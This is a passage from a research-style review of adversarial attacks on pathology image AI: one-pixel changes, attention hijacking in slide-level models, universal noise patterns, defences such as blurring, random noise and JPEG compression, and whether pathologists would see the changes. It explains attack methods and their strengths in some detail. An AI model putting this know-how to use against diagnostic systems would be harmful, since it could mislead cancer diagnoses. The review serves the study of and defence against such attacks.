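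The study did not measure visibility either, but its method limits the colours the pixels can have. The search sets each new pixel's red, green and blue values to either 0 or 255, whichever should do more damage, so the pixel must be one of eight colours: black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan or magenta. White could pass for bare glass, and black might be hard to see among very dark nuclei. The other six, including the pure yellow that Korpihalkola and colleagues' search produced, would look out of place in tissue stained with haematoxylin and eosin.

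*GreedyPixel* (2025) adds evidence that large pixel changes are effective but easier to detect, at least for software. It tested its attack on three networks trained to resist attacks. The attack fooled them on 83% to 93% of images when it could change each pixel by any amount, but on only 14% to 21% when a limit on ε kept each change small. A detection program caught 31.5% of the altered images without the limit and 8.5% with it.

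It is also unclear how far these results apply to newer pathology models. Many of these are vision transformers, which divide a tile into small squares and compare the squares with one another. Morshed and colleagues reviewed 32 studies and found none that measured a one-pixel attack on a vision transformer. The 2026 work on sparse attacks tested one network of a related type, which still classified 44.6% of the larger photographs correctly after 20 pixels had changed and 14.5% after 100. Its developers had trained it to resist faint noise, so the result could reflect its design, its training or both.

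### One pixel of a tile, or one pixel of a slide?

In the first TUPAC16 study, published in final form in 2021, Korpihalkola and colleagues changed one pixel in a tile of 4,096 pixels and recorded the detector's score for that tile. They wrote in the abstract that a "one-pixel modification of a whole slide image" can reverse the automatic diagnosis, but the experiment did not show this. The 15 mm square of tissue described earlier contains 3.6 billion pixels, enough for almost 900,000 such tiles.

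The claim has some basis, because a detector that processes each tile separately responds to the altered pixel in the same way however large the slide is. But the team did not combine tile scores into a result for a whole slide. An attacker would also need to know exactly how the laboratory's software divides the slide into tiles. The search chose its pixel for one particular tile, and if the software cut the slide a few pixels further to the left, the tile would be slightly different and the pixel might not work.

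The file format is another obstacle. The team stored its tiles as PNG files, which preserve every pixel exactly, but most stored slides use JPEG. JPEG usually records colour more coarsely than brightness, so it would tend to blur a lone yellow pixel into its neighbours. According to Morshed and colleagues, compression, resizing or noise removal can weaken or cancel a one-pixel change.

If the pixel did survive in the stored slide, it would be about 1/28 as wide as a lymphocyte nucleus at 0.25 µm per pixel, and it would blend into its surroundings as soon as the pathologist zoomed out.

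## How little of a slide must change to alter the AI's result?

Faintly altering one tile out of a thousand or so can change a slide-level model's result. In one test, adding noise of at most 4 steps out of 255 to a single randomly chosen tile cut a tumour-detection model's accuracy from 98% to 51%. However, the attackers had full access to most of the model, and adding random noise of a single step undid the attack almost completely. They describe the attack noise as imperceptible but report no test with human readers.

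### How one tile can outweigh thousands

If a model averages 10,000 tiles, each contributes a ten-thousandth of the result, so an attacker usually has to alter a large share of them. Attention-based models, which weight their tiles unequally, lack this protection. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling introduced attention-based weighting in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018), and according to *ReaMIL* (2026) it became the standard way to combine tiles.

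To set the weights, a small network computes a score sᵢ from the features fᵢ of each tile i, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into weights aᵢ:

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s_N)]

The slide's representation, z, is the weighted sum a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a_N f_N, and a classifier computes the result from z alone.

Because of the exponential, a moderate rise in one tile's score can increase its weight enormously. Suppose a slide has 10,000 tiles and all but one have a score of 0. For simplicity, each tile has a single feature, −1 for the 9,999 ordinary tiles and +1 for the remaining tile, and the model reports tumour if the weighted sum of the features is above zero.

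| Score of the odd tile | exp(score) | Weight of the odd tile | Weighted sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01% | −0.9998 | no tumour |
| 5 | 148 | 1.5% | −0.97 | no tumour |
| 10 | 22,026 | 69% | +0.38 | tumour |

An attacker who alters a few tiles can therefore change their features and also raise the scores that determine how much those features count.

Attention in real models can be even more lopsided than in the last row. *Exploiting Label-Independent Regularization from Spatial Dependencies for Whole Slide Image Analysis* (2026) shows a slide without disease on which one tile received 91.3% of the attention, while the other 1,738 shared 8.7%. That is only one slide, but *Attention-Challenging Multiple Instance Learning for Whole Slide Image Classification* (2023) also found that a tiny number of tiles received most of the attention. Ye, Hamidi and colleagues (2026), in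 *ASMIL*, treat this concentration as a known fault. To improve accuracy rather than security, they steady the attention during training with a reference model, which replaces the exponential with a function that levels off. With such a function, the odd tile in the example could never count for more than about twice as much as any other.

Whether altering a tile changes the AI's result depends on the margin as well as the tile's weight. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026) defines the margin as the distance from z to the nearest point where the classifier's answer changes. If the weights stay fixed, altering a tile moves z by the tile's weight times the change in its features. The features of a tile with a weight of 0.5 must therefore move at least twice the margin to change the result, and those of a tile with a weight of 0.01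 must move at least a hundred times the margin. The result is easiest to change on borderline slides, which have small margins.

A heavily weighted tile is not necessarily the reason for the result. Li and Su (2026) report in *GCE-MIL* that removing the tiles selected by attention barely changes a model's prediction. But removing a tile shifts its weight to the other tiles, which may support the same prediction. An attacker instead keeps the tile and its weight but changes what the tile contributes.

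### Attention hijacking

Yao (2022), in *Combating Extreme Adversarial Vulnerabilities in WSI Classification*, designed an attack around these weights. The target was CLAM, an attention-based model used here to tell two types of lung cancer apart on 1,001 slides. The attack finds the tiles that receive the most attention and shifts every pixel value in them by the same small amount, up or down, whichever pushes the model toward the wrong result. Yao altered fewer than 20 of an average 13,255 tiles per slide, or at most 0.15%, and moved each pixel value by 3 steps. The text says the model lost "significant accuracy" but gives no number.

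In most of the successful attacks, one or more of the altered tiles received an extremely high share of the attention. Yao calls this attention hijacking. It is the jump from the second row of the table to the third, and it happens even though the attacker tries to change only the final result.

When Yao made the noise stronger, the attack eventually became less effective because the altered tiles lost attention and therefore influence. Software might also detect the attack from a sudden concentration of attention, so Yao added a second step that slightly adjusts the pixels again to bring the tiles' attention back towards its original values.

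Training the model on altered tiles restored its accuracy under attack to the normal level. When Yao trained the whole system with five altered tiles per slide, it also withstood attacks that altered more than five. These tests used the same kind of attack as the training, so they provide little evidence of how well the model would withstand other kinds.

### One random tile

The AI's result can change even when the altered tile is chosen at random rather than for its influence. *The Butterfly Effect in Pathology* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2025) altered only one random tile on each slide. Each tile measured 512 × 512 pixels at 20× magnification, or about 256 µm of tissue on a side, and made up roughly 0.1% of the slide's tiles.

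Liu and colleagues attacked three slide-level foundation models, CHIEF, PRISM and TITAN. Their imagined attacker has a full copy of the foundation model but knows nothing about the classifier a hospital has added to it, or even what question the classifier answers. The attack therefore doesn't aim at a particular wrong answer. It looks for the change δ to the tile that moves the slide's representation as far as possible from where it was:

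maximise MSE(z′, z), with no pixel value changing by more than ε

MSE is the mean squared difference between the altered representation z′ and the original z. The researchers tried four standard methods of solving this on 300 slides for each of six tasks, and repeated each test four times with new random tiles. The table gives the percentage accuracy before the attack and after the method that lowered it most.

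| Task (possible answers) | CHIEF | PRISM | TITAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oestrogen receptor status, breast cancer (2) | 87.6 → 87.3 | 83.3 → 57.1 | 85.6 → 79.5 |
| Kidney cancer type (3) | 96.4 → 92.8 | 90.0 → 44.4 | 94.5 → 79.1 |
| Lung cancer type (2) | 93.1 → 91.6 | 93.1 → 54.5 | 96.2 → 80.9 |
| Tumour in lymph nodes (2) | 84.3 → 51.3 | 95.3 → 45.4 | 98.3 → 41.8 |
| Brain tumour type (12) | 90.6 → 85.8 | 89.9 → 28.3 | 95.9 → 66.6 |
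| IDH gene mutation, brain tumour (2) | 91.1 → 89.6 | 88.6 → 51.5 | 92.0 → 82.8 |

The paper's abstract gives the fall in accuracy as up to 20%, but the largest drop in its results is 62 percentage points, for PRISM on brain tumours. No corrected version appears to exist. Liu and colleagues also state that ε was 4 steps throughout this experiment, but the results for one of the four methods are identical to those they list elsewhere for 16 steps.

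The effect is large whichever figures are right, but the safest to quote are from that other list, which gives each strength separately. With 4 steps on one tile, accuracy at finding tumour in lymph nodes fell from 84.3% to 63.6% for CHIEF, from 95.3% to 58.8% for PRISM and from 98.3% to 50.9% for TITAN. CHIEF's drop is about 20 points, which may be where the abstract's figure comes from.

Attacks also make healthy slides look cancerous more easily than they hide tumour. About 40% of the lymph node slides in the dataset contain tumour, so a model that labelled every slide "tumour" would be right about 40% of the time. TITAN's accuracy of 41.8% under attack suggests that it came close to doing this. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded more often on healthy slides than on slides with tumour. One tile that resembles tumour can make a healthy slide positive,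 whereas hiding a tumour means outweighing all the real tumour tiles that remain. The mitosis detector that Korpihalkola and colleagues attacked had the opposite weakness, but it judged a single tile, so there were no other tiles to outweigh the altered pixel.

It is less clear why one random tile has so much influence. Attention hijacking is a plausible explanation, at least for a model that weights its tiles this way, but Liu and colleagues did not separate the effect of the network that processes the tiles from that of the network that combines them. They suspect that larger models are more vulnerable, because CHIEF, with about 29 million parameters, held up best, while PRISM, with about 1.2 billion, generally did worst. But the three models differ in many other ways, so this is little more than a guess.

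### More tiles or stronger noise?

An attack on a whole slide is limited by its strength, ε, and the number of tiles altered. Liu and colleagues varied these separately on two tasks. They first raised the number of tiles from one to eight, then altered only one tile and raised ε from 4 to 64 steps. The figures are accuracy in per cent, with the tiles altered one after another.

| Model and task | From one tile to eight | One tile, from 4 steps to 64 |
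|---|---|---|
| CHIEF, kidney cancer type | 94.2 → 80.4 | 89.8 → 89.6 |
| PRISM, kidney cancer type | 56.7 → 28.9 | 66.4 → 51.3 |
| TITAN, kidney cancer type | 79.7 → 34.0 | 81.7 → 76.4 |
| CHIEF, tumour in lymph nodes | 61.7 → 43.0 | 63.6 → 47.5 |
| PRISM, tumour in lymph nodes | 56.0 → 36.6 | 58.8 → 56.8 |
| TITAN, tumour in lymph nodes | 42.6 → 37.6 | 50.9 → 41.7 |

Altering eight times as many tiles caused a larger drop than making the alteration sixteen times stronger in five of the six comparisons. The exception is TITAN on lymph nodes, where altering one tile had already caused most of the drop. The columns come from separate runs and start at different values, so only the size of each drop is comparable.

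This makes the attack harder to see, because attackers can alter more tiles at the same faint strength instead of making the change stronger. A change of 64 steps would be far easier to see than one of 4, and pathologists would tend to notice attacks that needed it. Eight tiles are still under 1% of the slide. A pathologist would have eight altered tiles to come across instead of one, but none would look more unusual than a single altered tile does.

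### One pattern for every tile

At the other extreme, an attacker can alter the entire slide. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of the fixed noise pattern described earlier, with tests on more datasets and on whole slides.

The method compares a tile's features before and after adding the pattern. It measures their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. It then adjusts the pattern to make the similarity as low as possible, while keeping every value in the pattern within 20 steps. At each step of the computation, it also hides about half of the pattern at random, which makes the pattern work better on other models but slightly worse on the one it was computed against.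 The computation used 900 tiles and took 13 minutes.

Wang and colleagues tested the main pattern on seven pathology models. They had computed it against UNI2-h, whose accuracy fell to the 12.27% mentioned earlier, about what random guessing among the nine tissue types would give. GigaPath, which like Virchow2 was not used to compute the pattern, fell from 96.42% to 48.69%.

All seven are vision transformers, the design that Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues recommended in 2022 as orders of magnitude more robust than older networks. Their study used far fainter noise, and a design can resist changes of a fraction of a step but still fail at 20 steps, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to.

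The whole-slide test used SlideChat, which answers written questions about a slide. The researchers computed a new pattern against the network SlideChat uses to read tiles, and added it to each slide's tiles. Accuracy over all the questions fell from 54.2% to 49.1%. It fell further on oestrogen receptor status, from 79.3% to 60.6%, and on progesterone receptor status, from 70.4% to 61.2%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the damage to individual tiles accumulates across a slide. Their results show that some of it does affect the slide-level result, but the overall loss of 5 points is small compared with the collapse they measured on single tiles, and SlideChat was wrong nearly half the time even without an attack. Liu and colleagues did much more damage with one tile. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ, but the most likely reason is that Liu and colleagues computed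 new noise for each slide using the model they were attacking, while Wang and colleagues used a fixed pattern that had to work on tissue not used to create it. Evidently, the share of the slide that changes is a poor predictor of the damage unless one also considers how much the attacker knows.

The fixed pattern also has to be strong. Wang and colleagues report that raising ε steadily lowered accuracy on every model they tested but also made the pattern easier to see. They chose 20 steps, which is five times the limit that Liu and colleagues set but below the 33 to 48 steps at which one doctor could detect noise in the test described earlier.

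### What blurring and random noise can undo

Much of the adversarial pattern is fine detail, so blurring a tile before the model processes it should help. Wang and colleagues tried a low-pass filter, which removes detail finer than a set limit, and it largely restored accuracy.

The filters reduce resolution, which the researchers express as numerical aperture, a measure of how fine a detail a lens can resolve. A typical 20× scanner lens has a numerical aperture of around 0.75, and the mildest filter reduced the effective value to about 0.12. In their 112 µm-wide tiles, the finest repeating detail that survives this filter is about 4.5 µm across, compared with 1 µm in the unfiltered tile. The two stronger filters raise that limit to about 11 µm and 22 µm. A lymphocyte's nucleus is about 7 µm wide, so the mildest filter would blur it into a smudge, and the stronger ones would merge it with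 its neighbours.

Wang and colleagues call this loss clinically unacceptable. It would be if the pathologist had to read the blurred image, but a laboratory could blur only the copy that goes to the AI. An AI can evidently still sort tissue into nine broad types after some blurring, but it might not be able to count mitoses.

Their other, stronger objection is that an attacker who expects the filter can include it in the computation and produce a pattern that works through the blur. When they tried this, accuracy again dropped sharply on all seven models. Another defence, which adds specially trained inputs to the model, raised UNI2-h's accuracy under attack only from 12.3% to 14.4% and lowered GigaPath's from 48.7% to about 10%.

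A simpler defence worked surprisingly well for Liu and colleagues, who added random noise of up to one step in either direction to every tile before the model processed it. On the lymph node slides, accuracy under attack rose from 42.8% to 98.5% for TITAN, from 58.6% to 95.6% for PRISM and from 56.2% to 86.6% for CHIEF, each slightly above the model's accuracy before the attack. On the kidney cancer slides, all three models came within about a percentage point of their original accuracy.

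If one step of random noise can cancel the attack, the attack must depend on very exact pixel values. The adversarial noise probably wouldn't survive the JPEG compression of an ordinary stored slide. Liu and colleagues did not test this, and added the adversarial noise to tiles just before they entered the model. They also did not test an attacker who allows for the random noise, and the experience with the low-pass filter suggests that such an attacker could do better.

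Software can also look for the noise directly. Wang and colleagues trained a small network that recognised 99.66% of tiles carrying their kind of pattern and wrongly flagged 1.31% of clean ones. These errors hardly matter when the pattern covers the whole slide, because the network flags nearly every tile. But if only one tile in a slide of 18,000 carried the noise, it would be hard to pick out, because the network would also flag about 240 clean tiles.

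### What "imperceptible" rests on

All three teams describe their changes as imperceptible or hard for people to see, but none reports testing this on readers. Liu and colleagues state that a change of 4 steps out of 255 is generally considered imperceptible. They add that too much noise on one tile could become visible, but do not say how much.

Yao relies on example images, two of which show an altered tile among normal ones at 12 and 25 steps. Yao argues that finding one such tile on a whole slide would be "extremely laborious" for a pathologist, even at strengths that would be easy to recognise elsewhere. This claim is as much about the difficulty of searching a slide as about the difficulty of seeing the change. It is reasonable, but it is Yao's own judgement.

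Wang and colleagues give some reason to doubt that their pattern is invisible. Their abstract calls the changes visually imperceptible, but they report that the same pattern caused "clear visual perturbations" on tiles from another collection. They also describe a grid, often visible in the pattern, that follows the squares into which the models divide a tile, each 14 pixels or 7 µm wide. The grid contains small dark structures that resemble scattered cell nuclei. Wang and colleagues think these structures appear because every pathology model learns to focus on nuclei.

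Pathologists pay attention to nuclei too. If the structures were visible, they might make tissue look more crowded with cells than it is, which would change the pathologist's diagnosis. At 20 steps, they may well be too faint for that.

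## What happens to a small change when a gigapixel slide is shown on a screen?

When the whole slide is in view, each screen pixel blends hundreds of slide pixels, so one altered pixel makes no visible difference and a 50-pixel patch shrinks to a dot about 0.3 mm wide. At full resolution, a person with good eyesight could easily see a garish patch and probably a single bright pixel, but the monitor then shows less than 1/400 of the slide. It is harder to say whether faint noise would be visible, because that depends on the surrounding tissue and how heavily the laboratory compresses its files.

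The sizes and colour shifts in this section are calculated. The limits of eyesight come from experiments that used letters, stripes, lines and dots on artificial backgrounds, not tissue.

### One slide on one monitor

The 15 mm square of tissue described earlier was scanned at 60,000 × 60,000 pixels. According to Li, a diagnostic monitor should generally measure at least 27 inches and have 4K resolution, which is 3,840 × 2,160 pixels. *Display performance and standards for primary digital pathology sign-out* (Xiong and Sirintrapun, 2026) also considers this adequate. It recommends at least 160 pixels per inch, and a 27-inch 4K monitor has 163.

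At full resolution, each slide pixel takes up one screen pixel, so the monitor shows 0.96 × 0.54 mm of tissue, or 0.23% of the slide. A pathologist would need 448 screenfuls, in 16 columns and 28 rows, to cover the whole square.

Radiologists often follow a recommended pixel size, because a CT image has a fixed resolution. Xiong and Sirintrapun argue that pixel size matters less in pathology, where the resolution on screen changes every time the pathologist zooms. The size of an altered pixel on the screen therefore changes too.

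To fit the whole slide on the monitor, the viewing software shrinks 60,000 rows of pixels to 2,160. Each screen pixel then averages roughly 772 slide pixels, from a square 27.8 pixels wide, which is about the width of a lymphocyte's nucleus. If an attacker turns one of these slide pixels from black to white, a change of 255 steps, the average moves by 255/772, or 0.33 of a step. Rounding to a whole number removes this change about two-thirds of the time. Otherwise, the screen pixel changes by one step, which is far too little to see in a single pixel.

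Each time the pathologist zooms out by a factor of two, the effect of the altered pixel falls to a quarter of its previous size, from 255 intensity levels to about 64, 16, 4 and then 1.

The table gives the sizes of four changes, in screen pixels and in millimetres on a 27-inch monitor. At the intermediate zoom, each screen pixel covers 2.5 µm of tissue, and the slide fills about six screens.

| Region changed | Width in tissue | Share of slide | Full resolution | Intermediate zoom | Whole slide in view |
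|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 0.25 µm | 0.00000003% | 1 pixel (0.16 mm) | 0.1 pixel | 0.04 pixel |
| 50 × 50 pixels | 12.5 µm | 0.00007% | 50 pixels (7.8 mm) | 5 pixels (0.8 mm) | 1.8 pixels (0.3 mm) |
| 224 × 224 pixels | 56 µm | 0.0014% | 224 pixels (35 mm) | 22 pixels (3.5 mm) | 8 pixels (1.3 mm) |
| 1,024 × 1,024 pixels | 256 µm | 0.03% | 1,024 pixels (159 mm) | 102 pixels (16 mm) | 37 pixels (5.7 mm) |

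The last row shows the size of the tile that Liu and colleagues altered. If a model uses tiles at 0.5 µm per pixel, a patch looks twice as wide on the screen as the table shows.

A large region of faint noise may be invisible on the screen, because some values go up and others go down, and averaging cancels most of the change. If each value moves 4 steps up or down at random, averaging blocks of 10 × 10 pixels leaves about 0.4 of a step, and averaging 772 pixels leaves about 0.14. For noise of 20 steps, the same averaging leaves about 2 steps and 0.7 of a step, respectively. Adversarial noise is not truly random, and neighbouring pixels may move together, so somewhat more of it could remain. Even so, a noisy region 16 mm wide on the screen could look just like the tissue around it.

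If a patch has a different average colour from the tissue it covers, averaging does not remove that difference. A patch of random bright colours, for example, would average to mid-grey. With the whole slide in view, a 50-pixel patch of this kind would look like a small grey dot on pink tissue, without the pattern that misleads the model. It could easily pass for dust or pigment.

### If the viewer works differently

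These figures assume that the viewer weights every slide pixel equally and that someone rebuilt the coarser levels of the image pyramid after making the change.

Some software shrinks images by keeping only one pixel from each block. An altered pixel would then have a 1 in 772 chance of appearing in the overview, but if it did, it would fill a whole screen pixel at full strength. A 50-pixel patch would appear as one to four pixels in its original colours instead of a grey blur.

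The result also depends on whether the software averages stored pixel values or the light they represent. Stored values are not proportional to the light a monitor gives off, so averaging light gives bright pixels more weight. If a white pixel replaced one with a value of 60, averaging light would move the average by about 0.8 of a step, compared with 0.25 when averaging stored values. Rounding would then be less likely to remove the change, but nobody would see a difference of one step in one pixel.

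Xiong and Sirintrapun recommend using 10 bits per colour all the way from file to monitor, because this keeps faint gradients of stain smooth. Each step is then a quarter the size of an 8-bit step, so a shift of 0.33 steps becomes 1.3 steps and can remain after rounding. This helps only if the viewer computes the average itself, because a ready-made level stored in 8 bits has already been rounded.

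The second assumption matters more for large changes, because even the 1,024-pixel region is absent from the overview if the attacker alters only the base of the pyramid. The viewing software would not reveal the mismatch by itself. Li explains that modern systems load only the part of the image in view, so they do not need to compare one level with another.

### Can the eye pick out one pixel?

A pixel on a 27-inch 4K monitor is 0.156 mm wide. From 60 cm away, it spans 0.156/600 of a radian, or 0.89 of an arcminute (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree). According to Kalloniatis and Luu's *Visual Acuity*, the smallest letters a person with normal vision can read on a standard eye chart have strokes one arcminute wide. By that standard, the pixels are slightly too small to tell apart.

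Many people see better than the chart requires. In *Resolution limit of the eye*, Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2024) moved a display on rails towards or away from 18 people to find the finest pattern they could detect. For black and white stripes, the limit averaged 94 pixels per degree, above the 60 implied by the one-arcminute rule. The monitor in this example has 67 pixels per degree at 60 cm, so an average participant could have made out a pattern of single pixels at that distance. The pattern would have blended into a plain surface only from about 84 cm away.

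The limit also depends on colour. It was 89 pixels per degree for red and green stripes but only 53 for yellow and violet ones, which is coarser than the monitor's pixels. The pixels that made the mitosis detector err were mostly yellow, on purple tissue, so the eye would have trouble picking them out by colour alone.

But the pixel also differs in brightness from its surroundings, and detecting a dot is easier than resolving detail. Resolving two dots requires the eye to register the gap between them, whereas detecting one only requires it to register a spot that is lighter or darker than its surroundings. The eye's optics spread a tiny dot into a small blur, which can still be visible if the dot is bright enough. *The Visibility of Single Lines at Various Illuminations* (Hecht and Mintz, 1939) found that people could see a dark line only half an arcsecond thick against a very bright background,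 which is about a hundredth of the width of a screen pixel at 60 cm. A line is easier to see than a dot because it's long, so the result doesn't apply directly to a pixel, but it shows that one arcminute is not a limit on detection.

For small spots, the eye adds up light over an area. Kalloniatis and Luu give the rule, known as Ricco's law:

L × A = k

L is the spot's luminance, A is its area, and k is the constant that L × A must reach for the spot to be visible. A spot with half the area needs twice the luminance. The rule holds only for spots smaller than a certain size, but a single pixel is well below that size.

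On a standard monitor, a pure yellow pixel gives off about 12 times as much light as the purple used as an example earlier (100, 60, 140), whereas the brown pixel (100, 100, 0) gives off only 1.5 times as much. The extra light from the brown pixel, compared with the purple, is therefore about a twentieth of that from the yellow one. This is a good reason to think the team's colour matching made its pixels harder to see, though only a test with human viewers could confirm it.

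Moving back from the screen also makes a pixel harder to see, because doubling the distance quarters the area of its image on the retina. Korpihalkola and colleagues write that the bright yellow pixels in their images became less prominent from a distance.

All of this applies to the centre of gaze. Kalloniatis and Luu report that acuity falls by a quarter only 10 arcminutes away from it, or about 11 pixels on this monitor. At 10 degrees, about 11 cm across the screen, the limits Ashraf and colleagues measured fell to 41 pixels per degree for black and white and about 11 for yellow and violet. The monitor is 60 cm wide, so most of it is more than 11 cm from wherever the pathologist is looking. The pathologist could still notice a patch 50 pixels wide that far from the centre of gaze, but probably not a single pixel.

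### What tissue hides

Monitor makers care how visible one wrong pixel is because screens leave the factory with defects. According to a technical report from the European standards body CEN (2015), whether people see such a spot depends partly on its size, duration and contrast.

In *Visibility and annoyance of LCD defective sub-pixels of different colors*, Ho, Foley and Mitra (2006) simulated a pixel with a faulty red, green or blue part and placed it at random on a grey background. Participants said whether they saw it, where it was and how annoying they found it. Green faults were the easiest to detect and blue ones the hardest, and all became harder to detect as the background got brighter. Faults of every colour were much harder to detect on a textured background than on plain grey.

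Stained tissue is textured almost everywhere, and a pathology slide is bright, so both results suggest that an altered pixel is harder to see on tissue than on a plain grey screen. However, the texture in the test was grey, and the participants were looking for a fault. By contrast, *Imaging acquisition display performance*, a study of medical monitors, cites earlier evidence that one defective pixel can affect how people perceive a large area around it. A pathologist who did see an odd pixel might well blame the monitor, but could check by panning, because an altered slide pixel would move with the tissue and a screen defect would not.

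Contrast is the useful measure for faint noise. It is the difference between the lightest and darkest parts of a pattern divided by their sum. According to Kalloniatis and Luu, people can detect stripes with a contrast of only about 0.5% under good light. Noise of 4 steps in either direction around a stored value of 180 has a contrast of about 5%, and noise of 20 steps has a contrast of about 24%, so both seem far above the limit.

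But the 0.5% applies to stripes of the easiest width to see, with 5 to 10 light-dark pairs per degree. On this monitor, each pair would be 7 to 13 pixels wide. Noise that alternates from one pixel to the next has about 34 pairs per degree, and the eye needs much more contrast to see detail that fine. Strong contrasts in the tissue can also mask the noise.

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues tested one doctor, who could detect noise on tissue only when it reached about 33 to 48 steps. By comparison, a contrast of 0.5% is less than half a step. The fineness of the noise and the texture of the tissue could together explain much of this gap.

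By the same reasoning, noise should be easiest to see where there is little texture to hide it, such as on fat or bare glass. The fixed pattern from Wang and colleagues often contains a grid that repeats every 14 pixels. If the monitor shows the tile pixel for pixel, the grid has nearly 5 repeats per degree, close to the range in which the eye is most sensitive. Many of the pattern's values are also at the limit of 20 steps. However, Wang and colleagues describe all the altered tiles in their side-by-side comparison as almost indistinguishable from the originals, and one of the three tissue types they compared was fat. A pathologist looking at a larger area of noisy fat on a good monitor might still see the noise.

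Better monitors may not make small changes much easier to see. Xiong and Sirintrapun report that studies have found little difference in diagnostic accuracy between medical monitors and good consumer ones. However, those studies tested how well pathologists read disease, which doesn't depend on single pixels or changes of a few steps. Xiong and Sirintrapun also warn that fading brightness can hide weak staining, so a dim monitor would presumably hide weak noise too.

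### What JPEG removes

Laboratories usually compress a slide before it reaches the monitor, typically with JPEG or the later JPEG2000 format, according to *Evaluating JPEG2000 compression effects on prediction accuracy and storage efficiency*.

JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. At full resolution, a block is 2 µm wide on the tissue. JPEG describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. It then divides the strength of each pattern by a preset number and rounds the result, so a pattern weaker than about half its number disappears. The numbers are mostly larger for finer patterns. In the commonly used table for brightness, they range from 4 to 48 at quality 80 and from 10 to 121 at quality 50.

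The next table applies those numbers to three changes. The yellow pixel is about 145 steps brighter than the example purple, and JPEG spreads this difference over all 64 patterns, giving each a typical strength of 18. Noise that varies at random from pixel to pixel gives each pattern a typical strength about the same as that of the noise itself.

| Change | Typical strength per pattern | Patterns kept at quality 80 | Patterns kept at quality 50 |
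|---|---|---|---|
| One yellow pixel on purple | 18 | 48 of 64 | 22 of 64 |
| Noise of 4 steps | 4 | 14 of 64 | 0 of 64 |
| Noise of 20 steps | 20 | 55 of 64 | 25 of 64 |

These counts are approximate because real tissue already contributes to each pattern, and a small change can change which way a value rounds. They suggest that JPEG would remove most of the noise Liu and colleagues used, but that much of Wang and colleagues' stronger pattern could survive at quality 80. A single bright pixel would survive as a softer spot.

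Its colour would change more, because JPEG files often store colour at half resolution, with four neighbouring pixels sharing one colour. This step alone would turn the yellow pixel on purple pale pink, raising its blue value from 0 to about 214, and would turn its three closest neighbours brownish. If the detector reacts to the lack of blue, this would remove much of the attack, though the pathologist could still see a bright dot. Ashraf and colleagues question whether halving the colour resolution is as hard to notice as engineers assume, since people see red and green detail almost as well as black and white. But they find the assumption reasonable for yellow and violet, the colours that matter here.

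A 50-pixel patch spans six or more JPEG blocks in each direction. Compression blurs its finest detail but leaves its outline, average colour and larger shapes largely intact, so it remains about as visible as before. Whether it still fools the model depends on how much the attack relied on the fine detail.

*Quantitative Assessment of the Effects of Compression on Deep Learning* found that JPEG and JPEG2000 save space in pathology tiles by removing noise and subtle texture, which blurs the image at higher compression. The study also asked three pathologists, each working on a different task, for the highest compression at which they would still be comfortable marking nuclei, lymphocytes or metastases. Compression that preserves everything they need for such a task could still remove faint noise, although the study examined ordinary tissue and not adversarial changes.

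*HistoFID* (2026) found that saving 40 tiles as JPEGs at a setting of 50 made the files 7 times smaller. DICOM's figure for whole slides is higher, at 15 to 20 times, but slides include bare glass, which compresses far better than tissue. The ratio for a whole slide is therefore a poor measure of how much detail the tissue has lost.

The evidence on adversarial noise itself comes from photographs and measures the effect on AI models, not on human viewers. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016) found that compression often restored much of a model's lost accuracy when the noise was weak, but was not enough when the noise was stronger. In *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017), which tested small photographs and traffic signs, attack success fell most steeply between no compression and compression at quality 100, the gentlest setting.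 Heavier compression helped further up to a point, after which attack success rose again, possibly because the compression itself was confusing the model.

Attackers can adapt to JPEG compression. *Protecting JPEG Images Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) reports that standard JPEG fails against newer and stronger attacks, and the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites adversarial images designed to survive compression. Zhu et al. (2022) explain in *Adversarial Example Defense via Perturbation Grading Strategy* that as the noise gets stronger, some of it may move into coarser patterns, which JPEG keeps.

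Coarser patterns are also easier to see. JPEG's preset numbers reflect what people can perceive, so it tends to keep patterns that people see well. Two of the coarser wave patterns repeat every 16 and every 8 pixels. On the monitor in this example, that is about 4 and 8 times per degree, close to or within the eye's most sensitive range. An attacker whose noise must survive JPEG may therefore have to make it more visible at full resolution, unless the texture of the tissue hides it.

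## Would a pathologist look at the altered place and notice it?

A pathologist would probably never look closely at a small change in an arbitrary part of a slide. In one recent set of experiments, reading a lymph node slide took about a minute, long enough to examine only a tiny share of the tissue at full resolution. A pathologist will almost certainly look at a change in the tissue that decides the diagnosis, but may still not notice it. Radiologists often miss large, unexpected objects that they have looked straight at, but no comparable experiment has tested pathologists with adversarial patches.

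### A minute per slide

In *An experimental study of pathologist's navigation patterns in virtual microscopy*, Roa-Peña, Gómez and Romero (2010) recorded four pathologists reading six slides. The pathologists spent about half their time closely examining areas of interest and the other half moving around and zooming, according to a commentary by Mello-Thoms (2011), *The pathologist is not a lonely sailor on the sea*.

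Larger studies have logged what pathologists display on the screen. In *Characterizing Diagnostic Search Patterns in Digital Breast Pathology* (Mercan, Shapiro and colleagues, 2017), 87 pathologists each read 60 breast biopsy slides. The team described some as "scanners", who mostly panned across the tissue at a constant zoom, and others as "drillers", who zoomed in on one spot, zoomed out and picked another. Most leaned towards scanning, and on average 74% of the logged movements were pans.

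The slides were scanned at ×40, but readers viewed them at about ×9 on average, and the highest magnification in a reading averaged about ×28. If ×40 shows the scan pixel for pixel, each screen pixel blends about 20 scan pixels at ×9 and about two at ×28. Many readings therefore never showed the scan at full resolution.

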